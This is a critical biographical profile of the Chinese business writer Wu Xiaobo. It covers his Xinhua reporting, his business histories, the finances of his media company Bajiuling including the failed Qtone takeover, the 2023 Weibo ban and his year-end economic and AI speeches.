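# Wu Xiaobo: Chinese business journalist, historian of business and founder of the Wu Xiaobo Channel

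## From Xinhua reporter to writer of business history

Wu Xiaobo (吴晓波, born 1968) is a Chinese journalist and author who writes about companies and the people who run them. He worked for 13 years at Xinhua, China's state news agency, and made his name with books, above all *Thirty Turbulent Years* (激荡三十年), a year-by-year history of Chinese business from 1978 to 2008. He also founded the business publishing brand Blue Lion and the Wu Xiaobo Channel, a media outlet that began on the messaging app WeChat. At the end of each year he gives a ticketed speech on the economy. More recently he has become a commentator on artificial intelligence. Another person with the same name is a management professor at Zhejiang University.

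### Fudan, Xinhua and Wenzhou

Wu himself is the main source on his training. In October 2024 he lectured at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he graduated in journalism in 1990, and Wang Zhenyi (汪祯仪) reported the talk for the university newspaper in *校友吴晓波分享写作心得*. The degree and its date are secure because Fudan holds his student file. The rest is a successful alumnus's recollection of his youth, told to students, and calls for the same caution as any such talk.

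For three of his four years Wu edited the student union's weekly paper. The students drew it by hand and paid for it by collecting ten or twenty yuan at a time from opticians' shops. In a week without news, they announced in a headline that the issue had no lead story and left the rest of the front page blank. In his third year he joined a field trip for "future reporters" to villages and border garrisons in Jiangxi, Hunan, Hubei, Guangxi, Guizhou and Yunnan. Wu says this trip made him want to report on industry. He also found a biography of the American columnist Walter Lippmann in the library. He says he has reread one passage in it, about reporting as work that goes from the surface inward, more than a thousand times.

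A professor recommended him to Xinhua's branch in Zhejiang, the province south of Shanghai, and he started there in 1990 as an industrial reporter. Xinhua supplies stories to newspapers across China, much like Reuters or the Associated Press. Its reporters also write "internal reference" reports, which the agency sends to the country's leaders and does not publish. In *Thirty Turbulent Years*, Wu later explained what such a report could do, using an example from the Zhejiang branch. In the summer of 1983, a Xinhua reporter named Tong Baogen visited a shirt factory in a small Zhejiang county. Its director, Bu Xinsheng, docked the pay of slack workers and had sacked two of them, which was almost unthinkable in a socialist factory. Tong had doubts about the piece and filed it as an internal report. Hu Yaobang, the Communist Party's general secretary, picked it out and added an approving note.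 Ten days later Xinhua sent the story to newspapers across the country, and Bu found himself on the front page of his morning paper. A workers' newspaper attacked him as a despot, investigators arrived, and Hu again took his side. Xinhua then published 27 reports on Bu in little more than a month.

Zhejiang was a good place to watch private business because so much of it had started there, especially in Wenzhou, a city on the province's southern coast. By 1985 about 60 percent of Wenzhou's farmers had left the land for workshops, trade, transport and other services, according to Yang Xiaoquan (杨效泉, 2019), in *“温州模式”发展历程回顾及价值思考*. About 133,000 household and small partnership workshops produced more than three fifths of the area's rural industrial output. Du Runsheng (杜润生, 2000), who had run the Party's rural policy office, praised this in *解读温州经济模式* as a spontaneous order that people had built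 for their own benefit without anyone planning it.

In 1982 the police went after eight small traders in the Wenzhou town of Liushi for "speculation", a crime that then covered much ordinary trade. The best known of them, Hu Jinlin, sold electrical parts and had a turnover of 1.2 million yuan. As Wu tells it, Hu paid 60,000 yuan in back taxes, fled one evening without saying goodbye to his wife, and hid for more than two years. The police caught him the night he came home. He expected a heavy sentence or execution, but they released him as innocent after 66 days. In May 1990, the year Wu started work, the central government sent hundreds of officials to the same town, this time over shoddy electrical goods. In 2001, when President Jiang Zemin proposed that the Party admit private businesspeople, Beijing chose Wenzhou as the model for the experiment, as the South China Morning Post reported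 in *City gets down to business as model for rise of red capitalism*. Wu's 13 years at Xinhua spanned much of this change in how the state treated private business.

A few months after Wu started the job, the veteran reporter Hu Hongwei took him to Wenzhou to survey shareholding cooperatives, which issued shares like a company but kept some features of a cooperative, such as property held in common. The form gave small manufacturers legal protection, because partners could pool private money and still count as part of the collective economy. Wang writes that the survey was the country's first on the subject and that the resulting coverage indirectly helped legalize the system.

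The word "earliest" is hard to defend, unless it means the earliest by journalists. The city's official chronology of the reform years, *温州改革开放 年大事记*, dates Wenzhou's own rules for such firms to 1987 and calls them China's first policy document on the subject. A brewery in one of Wenzhou's counties had a charter as a shareholding cooperative the following year. The State Council, China's cabinet, sent people to Wenzhou three times between August 1989 and July 1991, and one of the papers they wrote dealt specifically with these firms. The local rules were therefore three years old when Wu arrived, and the central government had begun looking into the matter while he was still a student. "Indirectly" is more plausible, because the national debate was still open in 1990 and Xinhua's reports went to the people who would settle it. But Wang's article doesn't link the survey to any particular decision,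 and the claim remains a participant's impression.

Wu set out to become the best industrial reporter in Zhejiang within three years, the best at Xinhua within six and the best in China within nine. He says he met the first two targets, though there is no ranking to check this against. In 1997 he added the target of finishing a book every year. Each book takes him three or four years from idea to print, so he has to work on about four at once. A writer working at that pace will rely heavily on material that other people have already collected.

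### The Great Failure

He found a ready market. Wang Bin, who took over the publisher CITIC Press in 2001, described it in *中信出版社社长王斌谈出版业的未来* (2010), an interview with 沃顿知识在线, the Chinese edition of Knowledge@Wharton. He said that private firms were growing fast, state firms were being reformed, and the people running both were confused and had little useful to read. Wang had spent the preceding years importing 120 MBA textbooks. CITIC's first big success was the autobiography of Jack Welch, the head of General Electric.

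Wu's *The Great Failure* (大败局) also came out in 2001, while he was still at Xinhua. It described the collapse of Chinese companies rather than the triumphs of American ones. China Daily's *iAsk Xiaobo Wu* reports that it reached the bestseller lists despite being a serious business book, but gives no sales figure.

A book about companies chosen because they failed can show what those companies did, but not how many survivors did the same things. Reckless expansion looks fatal in such a book, though it may look like courage in a book about rich companies. This matters little in a cautionary tale, but it makes it hard to learn from the book why companies fail.

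Wu usually works from newspapers, published memoirs and what he saw as a reporter. He puts the events in order and explains them through the people involved. *Thirty Turbulent Years* is the fullest example. Academic economic historians, by contrast, use archives, account books and statistical series to test one explanation against another, while authorised company biographers rely on access that the company grants and can withdraw.

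### Thirty Turbulent Years

Wu had the idea for his two-volume history of Chinese companies in July 2004, when he was a visiting scholar at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. He spent an afternoon by the Charles River discussing Chinese companies with professors and students, and came away thinking that the subject lacked a solid basis for study. In the preface he complains that there was no proper library of cases, no reliable data and no connected history, so people judged Chinese companies by personal impression. On the evening of the discussion, he told his wife in an online chat that he meant to write the history himself. The two volumes took about four years.

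Instead of answering that complaint by compiling the missing data, Wu took as his model Sima Qian, the historian of the second and first centuries BC who wrote much of China's early history as a series of lives. He decided against a textbook because he did not want figures and models to bury the excitement and anger of the people involved. The book has an analytical frame, in which state, private and foreign firms gain and lose ground against each other over thirty years, but the preface is mostly about people and absurd rules. For example, a villager in the coastal provinces who carried more than three chickens or ducks on the back of a bicycle to the next village could go to prison for speculation. A minor official in Wenzhou once told Wu that reform often begins with breaking the rules, and much of the book illustrates that remark.

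Each year has a chapter that opens with a few lines from a poem, song or book of the time. A short portrait of one person follows most of the chapters in the first volume. The chapter on 1984, which Wu calls the first year of the company, has no separate portrait, but it is largely about founders. The chapter appears at length in Wu (2017), *激荡四十年* ("Forty Turbulent Years"), a three-volume edition from CITIC Press.

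Wu portrays Wang Shi, who later built the property developer Vanke, as a middleman in Shenzhen. A man from Beijing offers him the right to buy dollars at 3.7 yuan when the market rate is 4.2. Wang Shi buys ten million dollars, largely with borrowed money, and makes five million yuan. State trading companies held such rights, and people with official connections brought them to market. Wu writes that Wang Shi's firm laundered the rights.

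The scene then moves to Qingdao, where Zhang Ruimin, aged 35, takes over a ruined appliance factory that will become Haier. When he arrives, 53 workers ask to be transferred. The first of his 13 new rules forbids workers to relieve themselves on the shop floor. Soon afterwards he has 76 faulty refrigerators smashed, each worth about two years of a worker's pay.

In Beijing, Liu Chuanzhi, aged 40, leaves his desk at the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to start what will become Lenovo. He has a 20-square-metre gatehouse and 200,000 yuan of the institute's money, and soon loses 140,000 of it to a swindler who promised him colour televisions. The firm survives because the academy pays it 700,000 yuan to check and service 500 IBM computers, and because the engineer Ni Guangnan brings in a system that lets a personal computer handle Chinese characters. Wu points out that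 the system belonged to the academy and that Liu got it for free.

In the best pages, Wu draws on his experience as a Xinhua reporter to trace a rumour about a soft drink from one newsroom to the next. Li Jingwei, who ran a county distillery in Guangdong, got his new sports drink, Jianlibao, chosen for the Chinese team at the Los Angeles Olympics. A Tokyo newspaper speculated that the unfamiliar drink might explain China's 15 gold medals. Wu is sure that its reporter had checked nothing. A reporter from Guangzhou then turned the item into news that China's "magic water" was the talk of Los Angeles, and papers all over China reprinted it. Jianlibao's sales rose from 3.45 million yuan in 1984 to 16.5 million in 1985 and 130 million in 1986.

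He is just as good on a celebrated open letter of March 1984, in which 55 factory directors in Fujian province begged the authorities to "untie" them. Wu shows that officials were behind the letter, though people remember it as the moment when managers spoke up. Its main drafter was a deputy head of the province's economic commission, and the provincial Party secretary passed it to the newspaper with an editor's note he had written himself.

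The chapter is weaker where it generalises. Wu compares Liu with Michael Dell, who started selling computers that year at 19 with 1,000 dollars. Dell challenged IBM by selling directly to customers, while Liu became an IBM distributor. From this and the founding of Cisco, Wu concludes that Chinese companies trailed American ones in their vision of the industry, not in starting capital. A few founders are too few to support that conclusion, and the preceding pages suggest other reasons, including China's allocation of dollars by quota.

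Wu has since extended the history to earlier and later periods. 跌荡一百年 covers 1870 to 1977, and 浩荡两千年 covers the seventh century BC to 1869. A volume on 2008 to 2018 takes its title, roughly "big water, big fish", from the economist Zhou Qiren, whom Wu had asked for one phrase to sum up the decade. *China Emerging* is for foreign readers. According to its preface, which appears in Sogou Baike's *中国巨变*, Wu cut 700,000 words to 60,000 and added 250 photographs.

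### The Tencent history

Tencent, the company behind WeChat and the older messaging service QQ, gave Wu access to write its biography, which Zhejiang University Press published in January 2017. Publishers Weekly soon reported that 500,000 copies had been printed, but this is not a sales figure. The book also led the management list at JD.com, one of China's largest online shops, for two months. Publishers Weekly called it the only authorised biography of the company then available. Ding Chuan of CITIC's rights department said Wu had unprecedented access to Tencent's press-shy executives. This is probably true, but Ding's job was to sell the book abroad. The most important question is whether Tencent could read and change the text before it was printed, and the word "authorised" does not settle it.

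Other writers have approached Tencent differently from Wu. The journalist Lulu Chen tried to track down its founder, Pony Ma, for her own history of the company, with limited success, according to Five Books' *Influence Empire*. She kept her distance from Tencent, which limited her access. Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor, co-wrote a study that treats Tencent as a case in managing innovation, according to the University of Oxford's *China's Everything Online Company*. Unlike Wu, Fu and her co-author had a theory to set out.

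Management scholars can still use Wu's book. Wei Tian (卫田, 2020), who teaches at Fudan, recommended it in *管理学家圆桌谈* to founders and to researchers who study platforms. Wei liked how Wu shows China's internet companies copying, entering and fighting each other's businesses, and singled out the account of Tencent's clash with the security software firm Qihoo 360. But readers would most want a second source for that episode, since Wu had help from one of the two sides.

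### Memory, newspapers and heroes

The strongest case against Wu's method starts on the first page of his most admired book, *Thirty Turbulent Years*. The book opens on 27 November 1978, as Liu Chuanzhi arrives at the institute, picks up a flask of hot water, jokes with the old guard and takes the *People's Daily* from his pigeonhole. Wu then quotes Liu recalling how thrilled he was to find an article on raising cattle in that newspaper, after years of nothing but revolution. Wu checked and found no article on cattle, but he did find one on raising pigs, and he supposes that this was what Liu saw. He adds that the difference hardly matters.

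It matters more than he allows. The memory, as Wu quotes it, doesn't mention a date, a flask or a guard. The date comes from the pig article, which is Wu's guess. He has turned a vague recollection, wrong on the one point anybody could check, into a detailed scene set on a particular morning. To his credit, he lets the reader see the correction, but he leaves the scene unchanged.

Much of the book relies on similar material. Founders describe their beginnings twenty years later, when they are rich and have told the story many times, and the state owned the newspapers of the 1980s. Wu also did not always return to the places he wrote about. In *双面吴仁宝 天生企业家*, a review of a book on the model village of Huaxi and its Party secretary Wu Renbao, Wu (2008) mentions that he had visited the village years earlier and relied on published material when he wrote his history. That is reasonable for a survey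 of thirty years, but it means that errors in the press can enter the book unless he catches them.

Wu states in the preface that the history of business is essentially the story of entrepreneurs making history, but his own evidence often points to the state. In the 1984 chapter, a state bank funds Wang Shi, a state institute funds Liu, and a provincial Party secretary orchestrates the managers' revolt. Few of the founders would have got started without officials. Wu does ask in the preface what part the state played, and he writes at length about failures and convicts, so it would be unfair to accuse him of hero worship. But because he builds his history from portraits, it keeps returning to individuals. The later volume covers a somewhat wider range of people, with a portrait of a woman factory worker alongside those of founders.

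Wu anticipated much of this. In the preface to *Thirty Turbulent Years*, he admits that he had no training in history or economics, but says somebody had to do the work. He also warns that when a business story is smooth and vivid, the first duty is to doubt it, a warning that applies to the story of the flask of hot water. Ten years later, in the preface to the volume on 2008 to 2018, he called the earlier book's tone rather impassioned. He recalled how hesitantly the historian Eric Hobsbawm, at 77, had written about his own century, and called his own attempt perhaps a reckless venture.

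He still thinks the earlier book is his best. *信了30年的人生公式，被AI改写了* (2026), published by the Wu Xiaobo Channel in December, reported him as saying that he wrote it at 40, that nothing he had done in the 20 years since had surpassed it, and that his great challenge for the next decade was to "kill off" his 40-year-old self. He turned 40 in 2008, so the 20 years are rounded up, but his judgment covers the Tencent history and most of the companion volumes. The 2017 preface suggests one reason. Wu wrote there that the first thirty years were a creation story in which even the losers had charm, while the decade after 2008 belonged to capital, business models and regulation. He had trouble finding a word for that decade and had to ask an economist.

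## Blue Lion, the Wu Xiaobo Channel and the company Bajiuling

In the decade after 2008, Wu built up capital and developed his own business model. By 2019 he and his wife, Shao Bingbing, controlled a media and training company, and a listed education firm was offering 1.5 billion yuan for nearly all of it.

### Blue Lion

Blue Lion (蓝狮子), which Wu founded in 2005, publishes business books. He raised the money he needed for it, about 10 million yuan, from a venture capitalist. He told Gloria Ai, in China Daily's *iAsk* interview series, that he had known little about such investors. He did not realise at first that venture funds usually have a fixed life, often five or seven years with a two-year extension, and then have to sell what they hold. After three or four years he felt "tremendous pressure" because the investor would soon want to leave. The investor never reached his goals. Cao Guoxiong,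 who invested in Blue Lion in a later round, became Wu's partner in two investment funds.

A publisher of company histories can earn money from readers and from the companies in the books, which may pay for the research and buy copies for their staff and clients. Neither Wu's interview with Ai nor the papers from the attempted sale of his other company show whether Blue Lion took money from its subjects. If it did, those books are partly corporate publicity, even if the reporting is good. It would still be unfair to suspect Wu's own histories without evidence about them.

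### The channel and its customers

The Wu Xiaobo Channel opened in 2014, according to *吴晓波反驳钟睒睒* (National Business Daily, 每日经济新闻, 2026). It began as a WeChat public account, a page from which a publisher sends articles to subscribers inside the app. Bajiuling (巴九灵), the Hangzhou company that runs it, was founded the same year, according to *China's Qtone Education to Buy Famous Financial Writer's WeChat Account* (Zhang, 2019). The company's name sounds like the digits eight, nine and zero in Chinese, and it is called 890 New Media in Wu's English-language interview. The account at first earned revenue for Blue Lion, which later spun it off.

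*Popular WeChat Account Valued at 2 Billion Yuan Snapped Up* (Zhao and Shi, 2019) reports that the channel had more than 2.2 million followers by 2017 and that its articles drew about 73 million views in 2018. That is about 200,000 views a day, or one for every eleven followers. Advertising to this respectable readership would hardly justify a price in the billions of yuan.

The rest of the money came from sales to readers. According to *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易预案（摘要）* (Qtone Education 全通教育, 2019), the summary of Qtone's plan to buy the company, Bajiuling first used Wu's name to attract readers, then sold training and finance courses to the "new middle class", middle and senior managers, and the wealthy.

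By 2019 Bajiuling had four lines of business, according to Qtone. The first was general business content, which attracted the audience and the advertisers. The second was an academy for entrepreneurs who also invest. The third was the New Craftsman Academy (新匠人学院) for manufacturers, although Zhang (2019), in *SZSE Probes Qtone's Plans to Pay USD224 Million*, called it a marketing project. The fourth was paid knowledge (知识付费), the Chinese trade in courses, audio series and talks sold directly to listeners and readers. Zhang also listed e-commerce among the channel's sources of income. Qtone's summary doesn't include how much each line earned, so it doesn't show whether Bajiuling was mainly a publisher or a school.

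The academy for investors shows how closely Wu's journalism and selling were connected. In 2017 he announced on the channel that China had a new type of businessperson, the "entrepreneurial investor" (企投家), who had succeeded in the real economy and now also invested in other companies. Some people doubted the concept, but Wu told Ai that he had no doubts, and by 2019 his company was running an academy for these investors. Wu said that most of his own direct investments had failed and that he lacked the basic qualities of a professional investor, though he considered the two funds with Cao fairly successful.

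The first of those funds bought stakes in nine public accounts in less than a year. One was Shidian Dushu (十点读书), a book account with 2.5 million followers. The fund invested 3 million yuan at a valuation of 30 million, as Pei Qiuju (裴秋菊, 2015) reported in *十点读书：自媒体如何融资*. That is 12 yuan per follower. In 2017 Bajiuling raised 160 million yuan at a valuation of 2 billion, or about 900 yuan per follower. The comparison is rough, because Shidian Dushu was a young business taking its first outside money. But the roughly 75-fold difference suggests that Bajiuling's investors were paying mainly for what Wu could sell to his audience.

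### The Qtone deal

Qtone, a Shenzhen-listed company, had started with services that connect schools and parents. In March 2019 it announced plans to buy 96 percent of Bajiuling entirely with new shares. It argued that many of the teachers and parents it served belonged to the same middle class that bought Wu's courses.

Qtone valued the whole of Bajiuling at 1.6 billion yuan, a fifth less than the 2017 valuation. One shareholder, Zhixin Investment (挚信投资), refused to sell at that price, apparently because it would have lost money. According to the filing, Zhixin had paid 80 million yuan for its 4 percent stake in two instalments, in December 2016 and June 2017, which implies a value of 2 billion yuan for the whole company. At Qtone's valuation, the stake was worth 64 million yuan.

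Bajiuling therefore agreed to buy Zhixin out if the sale went through. It would return the 80 million with 10 percent compound interest, up to 103 million yuan, and cancel the shares. Subtracting 103 million from 1.6 billion leaves almost exactly the 1.5 billion that Qtone offered for the other 96 percent. Zhixin, which had objected, would have received cash at a price that valued Bajiuling at nearly 2.6 billion yuan, while the other shareholders would have received Qtone shares at a much lower valuation.

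Qtone was to issue 240 million of these shares at 6.25 yuan each. Its shares had last traded at 7.22 yuan, so on paper the sellers would get about 1.73 billion. But Wu and Shao could not have sold theirs for at least three years, and Qtone was in poor financial shape. Its revenue had fallen by 19 percent in 2018. It carried 1.39 billion yuan of goodwill, the amount it had paid for companies beyond the value of their assets, and expected to write off about 643 million of that. Its chairman had pledged more than 98 percent of his directly held shares as collateral. The 1.5 billion it proposed to pay for Bajiuling was more than its net assets.

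At the end of 2018, Bajiuling had total assets of 507 million yuan, of which 356 million was cash in the bank. Most of the price was for future profits, and the auditors had not yet finished checking the accounts needed to forecast them.

According to the list of sellers, Wu and Shao each held about 12.8 percent of the company, worth some 200 million yuan at the issue price. Together with colleagues and staff shareholding vehicles that acted with them, they held about 36 percent. The largest single shareholder was Anhui Xinhua Media, a state-controlled bookseller, with about 15 percent. Cao held a small stake, as did Toutoushidao (头头是道), the second fund he and Wu had founded.

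Qtone warned its shareholders that Bajiuling depended on Wu. The new lines of business had reduced this dependence, it wrote, but a serious mistake that damaged his image could still do great harm to both companies. Several terms of the deal were meant to limit the risk:

- Wu would stay for at least five years. He could not work in a competing business during that time or for two years after leaving.
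- Senior managers and key staff would stay for at least three years, with the same two-year restriction afterwards.
- Wu would compensate the companies for losses if he broke these promises, received a criminal sentence above a minor threshold, or damaged his reputation by breaking the law.

These terms would have kept Wu working and away from rivals, but they could not ensure that readers would keep trusting him. Qtone conceded that he might leave after five years, wait two more and start a competitor. If the audience lost interest in him and profits fell, the sellers might have had to compensate Qtone, and Wu and Shao could not have sold their shares until they had paid. But the two sides had not yet agreed on profit targets or compensation amounts.

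The Shenzhen Stock Exchange was unconvinced and sent Qtone 29 questions to answer by 5 April, according to *Pricey Purchase Plan for Popular WeChat Account Draws Regulator Scrutiny* (Shi and Han, 2019). The exchange asked whether a business built on one person's influence could last and how Qtone had valued Wu's intellectual property. It also asked whether Bajiuling had the licences it needed to publish news online, and whether Qtone was trying to manipulate its own share price. The year before, regulators' concerns had led another company to drop a 3.8 billion yuan purchase of a firm that managed WeChat accounts.

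By September the two sides could not agree on the price either. Qtone told the exchange that the deal might collapse, and blamed the channel's financial performance, the regulators and the economy, as Zhao (2019) reported in *Education Firm Warns Proposed $223 Million WeChat Account Acquisition May Collapse*. Yet in March Qtone had praised Bajiuling's strong profitability. Qtone also had to call a shareholders' meeting within six months of 29 March, when its board had approved the plan.

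The sale never went through. In August 2026 National Business Daily still described Wu as chairman of Bajiuling and gave the company's name in its joint-stock form, which the company would have had to give up under Qtone's plan. The channel's *AI越强，人越不能只把增长交给AI* (2026) promotes a course on growth that Wu and three other teachers gave to 120 business owners in Hangzhou that month, over two days and one night. The course covered economic cycles, strategy, brands and AI. Bajiuling also had a ticketed year-end show built around Wu, and seven years after Qtone's warning it still depended on him.

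### The Weibo suspension

On 26 June 2023 Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, suspended the accounts of Wu, who had 4.7 million followers there, and two other finance writers. A notice on Wu's page the next day said his account was banned for a "violation of relevant laws and regulations", according to The Malaysian Insight's *China censors prominent journalist who raised concerns about economy* (2023).

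Weibo's own statement was harsher, accusing the three of having "hyped up the unemployment rate", smeared the development of the securities market and undermined current policies, Ji reported in *China censors economic, financial writer Wu Xiaobo for 'hyping up unemployment rate'*. Liu (2023) noted in *China bans writers from Weibo for comments on stocks, jobless rate* that Weibo did not say which posts it meant. Time reported that outsiders could not work it out because Wu's recent posts had disappeared.

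Ji found a possible clue on another platform, Xiaohongshu, where Wu had said in late May that industry was sluggish, that private entrepreneurs as a group did not want to invest, and that manufacturing and property could no longer provide new jobs. His pessimism was not unusual, as the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 had just reached a record 20.8 percent. Weibo had also banned the economist Ren Zeping the year before, after he urged the central bank to print money to encourage births, and the strategist Hong Hao had lost his public accounts after bearish reports on China.

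The International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, condemned the ban. Time's report includes no comment from Wu. Ji wrote that Weibo had suspended him "again".

This was close to the risk that Qtone had tried to protect itself against. If the sale had gone through in 2019, Wu would still have been in his five-year service period when Weibo announced that he had broken the law. Lawyers could have disputed whether a platform's notice counted as proof.

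Wu kept publishing after the ban. His blog on the Caixin website lists 43 articles for 2022, 30 for 2023, 73 for 2024 and 154 for 2025. Bajiuling sold mainly through WeChat, so its business depended less on Weibo than the number of followers there might suggest.

### "Never sold my own freedom"

Sixteen months after the ban, Wu told students in a lecture at Fudan that in 34 years he had always been writing, always been on the scene, and had "never sold my own freedom" (从未出卖自己的自由), according to Wang's report. This claim is broader and harder to test than one about the freedom to write, which is how people sometimes take it.

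In the interview with Ai, Wu argued that financial freedom has to come before the freedom to write, because a writer who depends on an employer or on fees has to please whoever pays. He likes a saying, which he attributes to Roosevelt, that an intellectual needs a second career to live on. On this view, Blue Lion, the channel and the funds protect his independence as a writer.

There is some truth in this, but Wu's own career is an awkward example. In 2009, five years before the channel existed, he earned 7.5 million yuan in royalties, which made him the fifth-richest writer in China, according to Zhang. He could already afford to turn down money, if that was the aim.

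The businesses also brought in people Wu had to please. The channel takes advertising, and the academies sell courses to entrepreneurs and manufacturers, whom a business journalist is supposed to examine. Wu had learned at Blue Lion how hard investors can press when they want their money back, but Bajiuling took on more of them, including a state-controlled company. Through Toutoushidao he had also invested in the news app Toutiao and the audio platform Ximalaya, both large companies in his own field. These ties gave him more reasons to soften his writing than a writer living on royalties would have, though they don't prove that he did.

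The Qtone contract is a lesser problem for his claim. In exchange for shares, he was willing to promise to work for five years and not to compete for two more. Such terms are normal when a founder sells a company and would not have determined what he wrote, though he would literally have been selling some of his freedom.

The Weibo ban is the best evidence in his favour. Wu had a company to protect and strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about unemployment and weak investment in 2023, yet he spoke about both. But censors could remove his posts however rich he was. Gloomy remarks about the economy also offend officials more than they offend customers, and many of the business owners who take his courses probably agreed with him.

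A better test would be how he writes about companies when his own interests are involved. He came close to this in August 2026. Zhong Shanshan, the founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, said on state television that e-commerce platforms were middlemen who had killed city shops, and called for limits on their power. Two days later Wu replied that he agreed with seven or eight of every ten of Zhong's sentences. He shared Zhong's anger at opaque rules and at the squeeze on suppliers' profits, and said that both had to change. But he rejected the idea that online shopping was the enemy of shops or of the real economy, and complained that Zhong had offered no constructive remedy. 超聚焦 (2026) commented in *钟睒睒和吴晓波，都不是真的“恨”电商* that both men wanted to define good e-commerce.

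Wu's reply was balanced, and it contradicted one of the richest people in China. He was also defending a trade that had earned his channel money, and he had written Tencent's authorised history. Judging how much these ties matter would require knowing what share of Bajiuling's income now comes from e-commerce and from advertising by the platforms.

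## The year-end speeches and the turn to technology and AI

The business owners who take Bajiuling's courses can also buy a ticket each December to hear Wu talk about the economy at his year-end show (年终秀), where he reviews the past year in business and gives advice for the next. The show is now about artificial intelligence. 中华网's *员工不用AI怎么办？* (2026), a promotional notice on the news site also known as China.com, calls the 2025 show the "first" (首届). This can only mean the first under its new name, "AI Shines in China" (AI闪耀中国), because Wu gave a speech in the same format seven years earlier, looking back on 2018 and ahead to 2019.

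His best-known rival is Luo Zhenyu, the founder of the learning app Dedao (得到). In 2015, Luo started an annual New Year's Eve speech called "Time's Friend" and promised to give it for 20 years, according to He Wei (2020), in *Serious topics come to the fore in live talk shows*. Luo's speech is a four-hour broadcast that competes with television galas, while Wu's is a smaller event aimed mainly at people who run companies. At the end of 2017, Luo filled a Shanghai arena with 10,000 people and drew more than 11 million views online, according to RADII's *iGet Founder Luo Zhenyu Addresses Middle-Class Anxiety in New Year Speech*. Some attendees had paid 40,000 yuan for a pass to all 20 speeches.

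### Swans and rhinos

Wu's speech on 2018 covered marketing, manufacturing, new technology, finance and world politics, according to getAbstract's summary, *Economist Wu Xiaobo’s 2018 Recap and Forecasts for 2019*. He sorted the year's shocks into "black swans", which nobody had foreseen, and "grey rhinos", large and obvious threats that people had ignored until too late. The black swans included American sanctions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. The grey rhinos included the fall in Chinese shares, with the Shanghai exchange down 24.59 percent over the year and Shenzhen down 34.42 percent.

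These labels are memorable, but Wu applied them after the event, too late for investors to use them. The ban on ZTE also looks more like a gray rhino than a black swan, because it already existed on paper. In March 2017 ZTE had admitted in an American court that it had illegally shipped equipment to Iran, and Washington had suspended an export ban on condition of good conduct.

Wu also talked about companies rushing to list in Hong Kong, which he took as evidence that the mainland exchanges needed reform. About three months later, Qtone, listed on one of those exchanges, announced its plan to buy his company.

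Wu worried about the trade war's effect on technology. China wanted to upgrade its factories, but the United States and other governments had begun to restrict technology transfers and the sale of high-tech manufacturers to Chinese buyers. He saw hope in China's 2,600 robotics companies, more than any other country had, and in the spread of automation into even the most traditional industries. The number of companies is weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many make robots that factories want. Wu said in the same speech that the start-up frenzy had cooled, so some of the 2,600 may not have lasted long.

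getAbstract's reviewer liked the speech, but complained that Wu gave little detail on many of his predictions. This is a serious fault in a forecaster, since nobody can check a prediction later if it has no number or date. The reviewer also called him a "renowned economist", a title that Wu himself might have declined.

### The toilet seats

Wu's interest in technology grew out of his interest in factories, which he had covered for Xinhua since 1990. In 2015 he found a way to make the subject popular through the heated, water-spraying toilet seats that Chinese tourists were bringing home from Japan. Many of the seats were made in Chinese factories, some of them in Zhejiang.

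The state press was furious. The Global Times complained that the purchases made "a mockery of China's boycott of Japanese goods", according to Japan Today's report *China media mock Japan’s luxury lavatories* (2015). Other people laughed at the tourists for paying Japanese prices for Chinese goods. Wu wrote an essay about the tourists and explained at a forum in Shanghai what he had learned from them. The Shanghai Daily article *Innovate or face going down pan of history*, published on Shine, has the fullest version of his argument.

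Wu thought the tourists were behaving sensibly. They belonged to a new middle class that cared more about quality and usefulness than price, and Chinese manufacturers had not noticed. Manufacturers had grown by producing on a huge scale and undercutting each other until their profits were "razor-thin". This had worked while costs were low, but wages were now rising, the government had cut tax rebates, and the public had begun to object to pollution. Wu called cheapness, long the main attraction of Chinese goods, a curse in disguise. He told manufacturers to charge more, "the higher the better", because a company with no profit could not pay for new ideas.

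One of Wu's figures looks wrong. Shine reports that he had surveyed chains such as McDonald's and the clothing brand Metersbonwe and found that front-line staff's pay had risen by 11 to 13 percent over five years. Average pay in Chinese cities was rising by about that much every year at the time. Either the figure was an annual one or these workers were falling far behind everyone else. Only an annual figure would support his point about costs.

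Wu also claimed that no industry had ever progressed by being "only" cheap. The word "only" rules out most counterexamples, but the claim still undervalues low prices. Solar panels improved enormously while Chinese companies were competing on price, and much of that progress was in finding cheaper ways to make them. Thin profits can leave too little money for research, as Wu said, but they can also push manufacturers to rethink how they work.

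His practical advice was to find the customer before making the product, the reverse of the usual order. In "C2B", or customer to business, customers say what they want and the factory makes it. Wu's example was a furniture maker in Shenzhen that gave its shop staff iPads. They designed a room with the customer, changed it until the customer was happy, and then took the order. The company became an industry leader and increased its market share by about 30 percent. Furniture suits this model better than most of what Chinese factories make, because people expect to wait for a wardrobe and have odd-shaped rooms to fit it into.

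### Two predictions

Wu made two testable predictions at the forum, though he set no deadline for either. He expected the "gradual disappearance" of cheap, good-quality goods. He also thought wholesalers and distributors would become "redundant" because customers would deal directly with factories.

The first has not come true. Wu was thinking of phone companies whose bosses paced the stage like Steve Jobs and boasted of having the "finest" chips and cameras at a third of the price of an iPhone. The description fits Lei Jun of Xiaomi, which became one of the world's largest phone makers and now also sells a wide range of cheap household goods. In October 2026, 中华网 reported that Xiaomi had launched a massage gun for 209 yuan. Pinduoduo, a discount shopping app founded in 2015, grew into a rival to Alibaba.

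Wu's advice has proved better than his forecast. He had presented quality and low prices as alternatives, but some Chinese manufacturers learned to sell quality without having to give up low prices. His next show will draw on the Paris motor show, where Chinese car and technology brands were trying to win over Europeans with smart technology, according to another promotional text, 千龙网's *从义乌到巴黎，2026吴晓波科技人文秀观察中国企业AI实践* (2026).

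The second prediction was half right. Wu saw that traditional shops were in trouble because they relied on what he called "information asymmetry". A garment that cost 100 yuan at a wholesale market could sell for a dozen times as much in a department store, because shoppers could not find out the wholesale price. The internet let them find out, but middlemen did not disappear, because online platforms took over much of their role, which Zhong Shanshan complained about in August 2026. Old-fashioned wholesalers have also survived. Wu's other source of material for the 2026 show is Yiwu, a city in Zhejiang with one of the largest wholesale markets in the world. Its traders do the job he expected to vanish, though they are not quite the people he had in mind, since they sell largely to foreign buyers.

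The toilet-seat story helped Wu's business whether or not his predictions were accurate. It was about middle-class buyers who wanted better things and manufacturers who needed to learn how to make them, and by 2019 Bajiuling was selling courses to both groups.

### AI Shines in China

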